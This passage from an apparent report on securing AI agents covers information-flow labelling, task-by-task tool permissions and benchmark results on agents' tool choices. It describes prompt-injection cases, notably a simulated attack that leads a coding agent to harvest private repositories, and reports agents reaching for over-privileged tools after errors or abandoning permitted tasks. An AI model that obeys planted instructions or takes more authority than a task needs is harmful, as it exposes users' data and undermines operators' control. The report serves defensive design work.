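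Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" without a language model. They generated thousands of tasks, each with 4 to 20 linked tool calls, divided the tools among several agents, and marked some calls as sensitive. They then measured the share of calls that returned sensitive data or ran after the agent's label had risen.

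How the agents were connected affected how far labels spread. When a coordinating agent relayed all messages, it picked up the sensitive label and spread it to agents that didn't need the data. With 4 sensitive calls out of 20, this added about 5 percentage points compared with direct connections. Longer tasks increased the avoidable spread. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the share of high-label calls in every arrangement, which supports the hospital's decision to have a separate patient-records agent.

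No arrangement removed the problem. Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need a way to lower labels. Their measure probably overstates the loss, because a call with a high label still goes through if the server is cleared for it. They plan to test real agents next.

A new session starts with a low label but an empty context. SEAgent's memory can restore some of what the agent had learned, as long as the model that selects earlier items leaves out sensitive ones that aren't needed for the next request.

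### Who labels the data and tools

GitHub's MCP server can now label its results according to whether a repository is public or private. Most servers can't do this. Microsoft offers an experimental gateway that adds labels to other servers' results, but for each tool someone has to describe the output format, write code that works out the label, and choose or write a policy.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers, in which data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. If the hospital forgot to label its records server, the agent could read a diagnosis and then send it to a search engine without being blocked. This default is the opposite of fail-safe, and Microsoft asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

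A model can do some of the labelling. Ji and colleagues had people and o1 label the same 80 tools independently. Agreement was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The model rated a tool for opening web pages low, while people rated it moderate because it could lead to a phishing site. SEAgent's rules don't restrict actions rated low, so this kind of mistake could let an attack through.

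Users also supply data, and Costa and colleagues treat a user's message as trusted and public by default. If the doctor types the patient's name and diagnosis into the request, the first web search could disclose them before the agent has opened any record. The hospital could label every doctor's message as patient data, but that would block web searches from the start. It could instead scan each message for patient details and label only the messages that contain them, though a scan might miss an unusual description.

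Labelling too much as sensitive can also restrict the agent unnecessarily. If every result from the records server counts as patient data, the agent would lose access to the web after reading a public drug leaflet stored there. Labelling each field or document separately would avoid this but take more work.

Some labels will be wrong, so the hospital should also keep its limits on which servers each agent can reach. Denning likewise concluded that a practical system needs to control both access and flow.

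### Releasing data to a lower level

Sometimes an agent has a good reason to send out part of what it has read. Declassification means lowering the secrecy label of chosen data, and endorsement means deciding to trust data from an untrusted source for a particular purpose. The model can't make either decision safely, because planted text might influence it.

Endorsement can save a lot of approvals. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten things to do. If the user reads and endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again, whereas otherwise it needs approval for each one. But if the user misses a planted instruction in the email, the agent will treat that as trusted too.

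Kolluri and colleagues left a similar option for declassification out of Prudentia because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. A patient's kidney results may be appropriate to send to a specialist in a referral but not to a search engine. They prefer that a person approve the specific call.

For the doctor's second web search, the hospital could use the same reviewed handoff it uses between its zones and run the search in a new session that contains only the approved terms. Before approving the search terms, the doctor should check them for details the search doesn't need, because the first session has already read web pages, and text planted in those pages could have caused it to add such details. The patient-records session would keep its high label, and the doctor's approval would cover only that search.

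## Granting tools task by task, and the cost in finished work

The doctor's approval in that example covers a single search. An operator could grant an agent's tools the same way, starting with very few and adding others only when a task needs them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a version of this in which the model can also see how much authority each tool carries. Software outside the model still enforces the limits, but the model can take them into account when planning and, if two tools would both do the job, pick the one with less authority.

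They argue that models need this information because models often pick a tool with more authority than the task requires. They cite a finding that 6 of 11 agents did so in more than 30 per cent of 544 scenarios.

### Where the 30 per cent figure comes from

The finding comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a test called ToolPrivBench. In each scenario, an agent gets one task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary and three have more authority. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications, while a more powerful one skips those by writing directly to the database.

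The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns to finish. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did this in 64.9 per cent of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did it in 9.7 per cent, or 53 scenarios. In 5 of those it picked a powerful tool first, in 13 it tried one ordinary tool beforehand, and in 35 it tried two.

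The 30 per cent figure therefore reflects how agents react to errors more than what they choose first. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the test on two small Qwen models with and without the errors. When every tool worked, the models used a powerful tool in 6 and 8 per cent of scenarios. With the errors, they turned to one too early in 63 and 57 per cent. An operator with reliable tools should see fewer of these choices than the 30 per cent figure suggests. Results also depend on the set-up, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.9 per cent in the original test and 12.9 per cent in the rerun.

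An allowlist doesn't prevent this behaviour, because the agent has permission to use all six tools. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably prevent it either. After such training, Ministral 8B's rate fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. This is understandable, because changing an employee's manager isn't a harmful request. Yang and colleagues had more success training models specifically to prefer weaker tools, which cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 per cent and barely affected its scores on general tests.

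### How elastic least privilege works

Parkinson and colleagues propose three limits on an agent's access. The baseline is what the agent can always reach. The envelope, which the agent's owner sets in advance, is the most it can gain without a change of policy. The ceiling, which the organisation's security team sets, rules out certain actions and combinations. One forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. This combination is slightly broader than Willison's "lethal trifecta".

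The agent can borrow access beyond its baseline, up to the envelope, but doing so uses up a budget:

```
cost per minute = multiplier × total power of the borrowed access
```

Reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three parts of the forbidden combination and 3 when it has two. The software blocks any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

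The paper illustrates this with a coding agent connected to GitHub. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which strangers can write, so every session starts with one of the three parts:

1. The user asks the agent to fix a fault in a public repository. The tool list shows that reading the code would cost 1.5 units a minute, and that reading and writing it would cost 12.
2. The agent borrows read access and spends six minutes finding the fault, which costs 9 units.
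3. It then borrows write access, which raises the multiplier to 3. A surcharge for repeated requests brings the cost to 14 units a minute.
4. Six minutes later, the agent submits the fix and gives up both kinds of access. The job has cost 93 units.

Borrowing both kinds of access at the start for 20 minutes would have cost 240 units and left the agent able to change code for more than three times as long, so the cheaper plan is also safer. The agent can also see the charge for unused access, which gives it a reason to return that access early.

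The software grants a request if it stays within the envelope and the ceiling, and if the budget would cover ten minutes of access. If the budget is too small, the software prompts the owner. Borrowed access ends when the agent returns it, when the budget runs out, or when a time limit expires (in the example, 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing). If the agent borrows the same access in task after task, the software suggests that the owner add it to the baseline.

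The paper also simulates an attack like the one on the GitHub server. A planted instruction makes the agent request one private repository after another and then try to publish their contents. The ceiling blocks publication because the session already has untrusted input and private data. It blocks a second attempt after the agent has lost access to the private repositories, because the session keeps its label. By then the agent has had access to eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each. The owner has a good chance of noticing the attack, because a single request for 22 more repositories arrives during a task that was supposed to summarise issues.

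The ceiling stopped the leak, while the budget only limited how much the agent could read. Starting with a full budget of 600 units and regaining 5 a minute, the agent can use at most 900 units in an hour without the owner's approval. Reading a private repository uses at least 3 units a minute in this session, so the agent could keep read access to the equivalent of at most five repositories for the whole hour. But copying a file takes only seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues advise operators to forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

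The ceiling also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project. A new session wouldn't help if the task still needed the same private data and untrusted input. Someone would have to approve an exception or prepare a cleaned copy for a separate session.

Nobody has built this system yet. The paper's simulation uses numbers the researchers chose to make the behaviour visible, so it doesn't show how often the budget would interrupt real work. The guarantees also assume that the labels are correct and that nothing can bypass the software that issues credentials. An old access token on a programmer's laptop would break the second assumption.

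### What models did when they could see the cost

The proposal depends on models using the information they get. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues tested whether they do, using eight models on ToolPrivBench with no enforcement. In some runs, they added a note to each tool's description that gave its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In others, they told the model to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after an error, or used both the note and the instruction.

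With Qwen3.5-397B, the notes halved the rate of early escalation, from 38.4 to 19.1 per cent. But the model still used a powerful tool at some point in 73 per cent of scenarios, compared with 77.2 per cent without the notes. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then escalated, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second try. The benchmark's main measure doesn't count these late escalations, so it made the notes look more effective than they were.

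Combining the notes with the instruction worked much better. Qwen3.5-397B then completed 51.1 per cent of tasks without any powerful tool, up from 18.8 per cent. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone did slightly or clearly better than the combination. Claude rarely escalated in any condition, but it often tried each ordinary tool once and then reported that it couldn't finish. With the instruction, it safely completed 30 per cent of tasks, up from 11.9 per cent. So for some agents, advice to retry may recover more work than wider permissions.

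The content of the notes mattered, because a note about each tool's typical response time didn't reduce early escalation in any model. The cost notes also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's task completion from 82 per cent to 45.2 per cent. The model often failed because it called tools that didn't exist.

These results probably show the notes at their best, because the costs separated ordinary tools from powerful ones perfectly in every scenario. When the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the costs with random numbers, the notes still had most of their effect on two small models. That helps if an operator makes a few mistakes, but it also means a model may follow a false label. The operator should therefore set the costs itself rather than accept them from a tool server. The experiment didn't test visible costs together with an enforced budget, which is what the proposal recommends.

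### Deciding what a task needs

Any system that grants access task by task has to work out which access each task requires. The systems researchers have built so far get this information from different sources.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permissions that online services already define. It groups tool calls by OAuth scope and treats a scope that covers more tools as broader. The agent submits a plan, and software calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers it. The user approves any new scope, much as on a phone, and the software checks every later call. In the researchers' tests, commercial models asked to choose the smallest set themselves were right only 70 to 83 per cent of the time, and open models 20 to 34 per cent.

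However, MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes for the agent's plan, and the plan may include steps that the user never wanted. The user has to notice these steps when approving the scopes, which is a weak safeguard if requests are frequent. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18 and 60 per cent of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. Parkinson and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that people using its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. MiniScope also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a scope it already has.

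There may not be a single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's researchers don't discuss whether their answer is unique. Suppose the clinic's agent could find a free appointment either by reading every patient's bookings or by using a tool that can change one doctor's calendar. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide whether exposing data or allowing changes is worse.

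*Progent* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes the policy from the user's task and updates it during the work. The policy can restrict a tool's arguments as well as its name, so the clinic's agent might be allowed to email only one address. Ordinary software enforces the policy and checks mathematically whether each update widens or narrows access. The agent can lose access automatically but needs approval to gain more. This limits the harm from a bad update, though the first policy could still be too broad or too narrow.

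*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes an agent's tool list at each step. It first uses software and a model to find the agent's tools, test what they do and label each one low-risk or high-risk. By default, tools that only read are low-risk. While the agent reads and searches, it keeps all the low-risk tools. When it proposes a high-risk call, it sees only the high-risk tools it has proposed, and a separate model decides whether the call fits the task. If the agent proposes both kinds of call at once, the high-risk call waits.

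That separate model doesn't see the agent's reasoning, which may already have gone wrong. But it relies on a progress summary that draws on tool results, so text planted in those results might still influence it. The default labels would also be too loose for the hospital, because they count web search as low-risk, which leaves it available after the agent has opened a patient's record. The hospital would need to change the label for web search or add information-flow rules.

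*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) introduces the most rigid approach, risk-aware causal gating (RACG). For each tool, people write a contract listing what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what must authorise it. Software then searches for a sequence of tools that leads to the user's goal, and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. If the user wants to reply to an email about a budget, the tool for sending email stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user only wants a summary, that tool never appears.

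The researchers tested these systems on different tasks and sometimes measured different things, so the table doesn't rank them:

| System | What it restricts | Who writes the policy | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic least privilege | Extra access, by cost and time | Owner and security team | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| MiniScope | Scopes on online services | Software, from existing scopes; user approves | Not among its main tests | Not among its main tests | 1–6% |
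| Progent | Tools and their arguments | A model; widening needs approval | Reduced on AgentDojo | Clear loss on AgentDojo, according to Betser and colleagues | Model has to write and update policies |
| AgenTRIM | Tools visible at each step, and high-risk calls | Software and a model; operator can change risk labels | Lower on AgentDojo than with no defence | More on AgentDojo than with no defence | Extra model calls to track progress and check risky calls |
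| RACG | Tools visible at each step | People who write tool contracts | 0% on RiskGate, against 100% with all tools visible | 100% on RiskGate, same as with all tools visible | Not measured |

Even the two AgentDojo rows aren't a fair comparison, because Betser and colleagues took the results for Progent and other recent defences from those systems' own papers and didn't rerun them under the same conditions.

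The perfect scores for RACG need even more caution, because Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, attacks and contracts in RiskGate themselves. Their main test used a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible. No attacks succeeded when they tested seven language models on the 80 hardest tasks either. As with Uppala's proxy, this result depends on correct rules and not on the model, and the test doesn't show that people could write accurate contracts for a hospital's tools. When the researchers let planted text forge an authorisation, 25 per cent of attacks succeeded.

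A poorly chosen setting in RACG can also block legitimate work. The setting is a number that controls how strongly the software avoids risky tools. When Iyer and Babu set it too low, the software looked for short, risky routes and then blocked them. Half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed, even though a longer, permitted route existed. In this case, a higher setting would have let more work through.

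### Why access should end with the subtask

An agent may need a tool for only one part of a job, and leaving it available for the rest can be dangerous. Suppose a doctor lets the hospital's agent correct a medication list and then asks it to summarise a letter from another clinic. If the agent can still change medications, text planted in the letter could trick it into changing them. Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls this leftover access "lingering authority".

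Checking each call doesn't solve the problem if the check only tests whether the agent still has permission. *CreepScope* (2026) likewise distinguishes authorising individual calls from maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts.

Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO system ends an agent's access when a subtask finishes. In one example, a coding agent has to add a time limit in one file and carry the change into a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, PORTICO checks a list of permitted requests and issues a temporary pass to read and edit it. Once the tests succeed, PORTICO cancels the pass. If the agent tries to use the pass again, PORTICO rejects the call before it affects the file.

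Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of cancellation by comparing PORTICO with a system that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed the same share of tasks. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse expired access, while the other system allowed all 10. The tests were small and used prepared tasks, but they suggest that access can be ended promptly without reducing how much work agents finish.

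The end of a subtask has to be marked by an event that the agent can't fake or postpone. For code, passing tests are a reasonable signal, and at the hospital it could be the doctor signing the corrected list. A time limit is easier to set up but less exact. Under the elastic proposal, an agent that needed write access for two minutes could keep it for 20 unless it gave the access up. A time limit is still useful as a backup for a subtask that never finishes.

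Ending access too early causes false denials. If the tests succeed but the programmer later notices a mistake in the second file, the agent needs new access, and PORTICO requires a new event or a person's approval before granting it. After access ends, the agent retains the data it has read, so the hospital would still need to restrict where the agent can send data.

### When fewer tools help

Limiting tools doesn't always reduce how much work agents finish, and it can save space in the model's context, as GitHub found with its own server. In RiskGate, showing all of the roughly 100 tools used an estimated 29,875 tokens per task, compared with 1,350 under RACG, a saving of about 95 per cent. The estimate counts only the text of the tool definitions, so a real bill would fall by less.

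Safety checks can reduce the token savings. Across the seven language models, RACG used an average of 2,456 tokens per task, about 17 per cent more than a similar filter that ignored risk, because it sometimes added a confirmation step.

The evidence that shorter lists make agents more accurate is weaker. Uppala's filtered lists helped Llama choose the right tool but made Qwen worse at it. AgenTRIM's agent completed more tasks than the undefended one even when nobody attacked it, and used only about a quarter of its available tools. But AgenTRIM also breaks the work into short steps and keeps a summary of progress, so the shorter list may not be the reason. RiskGate provides no evidence either way, because its agent completed every task even with all the tools visible.

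A short list also has to contain the right tools. One of the simpler filters in RiskGate picked ten tools by matching words in the user's request, and it hid the next tool the task needed in 18 per cent of steps. An operator gains most by removing tools that a workload never uses, such as a payment tool in an agent that writes leaflets. Each further cut is more likely to remove a tool the agent needs.

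### One hundred tasks under two policies

Whether a tighter policy is worth its false denials depends on how much harm a breach would do. As an invented example, suppose an agent receives 100 legitimate tasks and 10 attacks in a month. Each finished task saves £20 of staff time, and each false denial costs £5 to sort out.

Under a loose policy, the agent finishes 98 tasks, wrongly refuses 2 and lets 4 attacks succeed. Under a tight policy, it finishes 86 tasks, wrongly refuses 14 and lets 1 attack succeed. If H is the harm from one successful attack, the two policies are worth:

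```
loose: (98 × £20) − (2 × £5) − (4 × H)  = £1,950 − 4H
tight: (86 × £20) − (14 × £5) − (1 × H) = £1,650 − H
```

The tight policy gives up £300 of work to prevent three breaches, so it is better if a breach costs more than £100. For the hospital's newsletter, a breach might mean £30 of rewriting. The loose policy is then worth £1,830 and the tight one £1,620, so the hospital should choose the loose one.

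Suppose a breach of patient records costs £50,000. The hospital loses far less under the tight policy than under the loose one, but it still loses £48,350 a month. It would do better not to use the agent at all, which supports the six agencies' advice in this case.

The answer changes if attacks are rarer. With one attack for every 1,000 legitimate tasks, the loose policy would allow an average of 0.04 breaches per 100 tasks and the tight policy 0.01. For patient records, the loose policy would then lose £50 per 100 tasks, while the tight policy would gain £1,150, so the agent would be worth using only with the tighter limits. For the newsletter, the loose policy would still be better, and the break-even point would rise from £100 to £10,000 per breach.

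A false denial can also do more harm in sensitive work. If it delays a patient's treatment, £5 is much too low an estimate of its cost. In the example with rare attacks, the two policies would be equally bad at £105 per false denial, and both would be worse than having no agent. A hospital should therefore send a blocked urgent request straight to a person who can complete it, instead of just showing the doctor an error message.

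An average also hides the worst outcomes. A hospital might reasonably refuse a small chance of a fatal medication error even if the calculation came out positive. That is a reason to combine a budget for ordinary risks with a fixed ban on the worst actions, as the elastic proposal does. Task-by-task access could also improve on the tight policy if it blocked as many attacks but wrongly refused fewer tasks.

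### What a survey can say about excess access

To use this calculation, an operator needs to know how much tightening access reduces breaches in practice. Teleport, a company that sells access controls, published a survey in 2026 that linked excess access for AI systems to security incidents. The link is plausible, but a survey can't establish that the excess access caused the incidents.

Organisations that use agents heavily may both grant more access and have more incidents because their agents do more. Incidents could also lead companies to discover excess access, because a company usually examines its permissions after an incident and finds access that companies without incidents never look for. Companies with good monitoring may report more incidents because they detect more of them. Teleport also has a commercial reason to emphasise the link between access and incidents.

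A hospital could get better evidence by tightening access in some departments before others, in random order, and comparing similar workloads. Serious breaches would probably be too rare to count, so it could send harmless test attacks to both groups and record how many succeeded. From the same logs, it could count false denials, unfinished tasks and time spent on approvals, then put its own numbers into the calculation.
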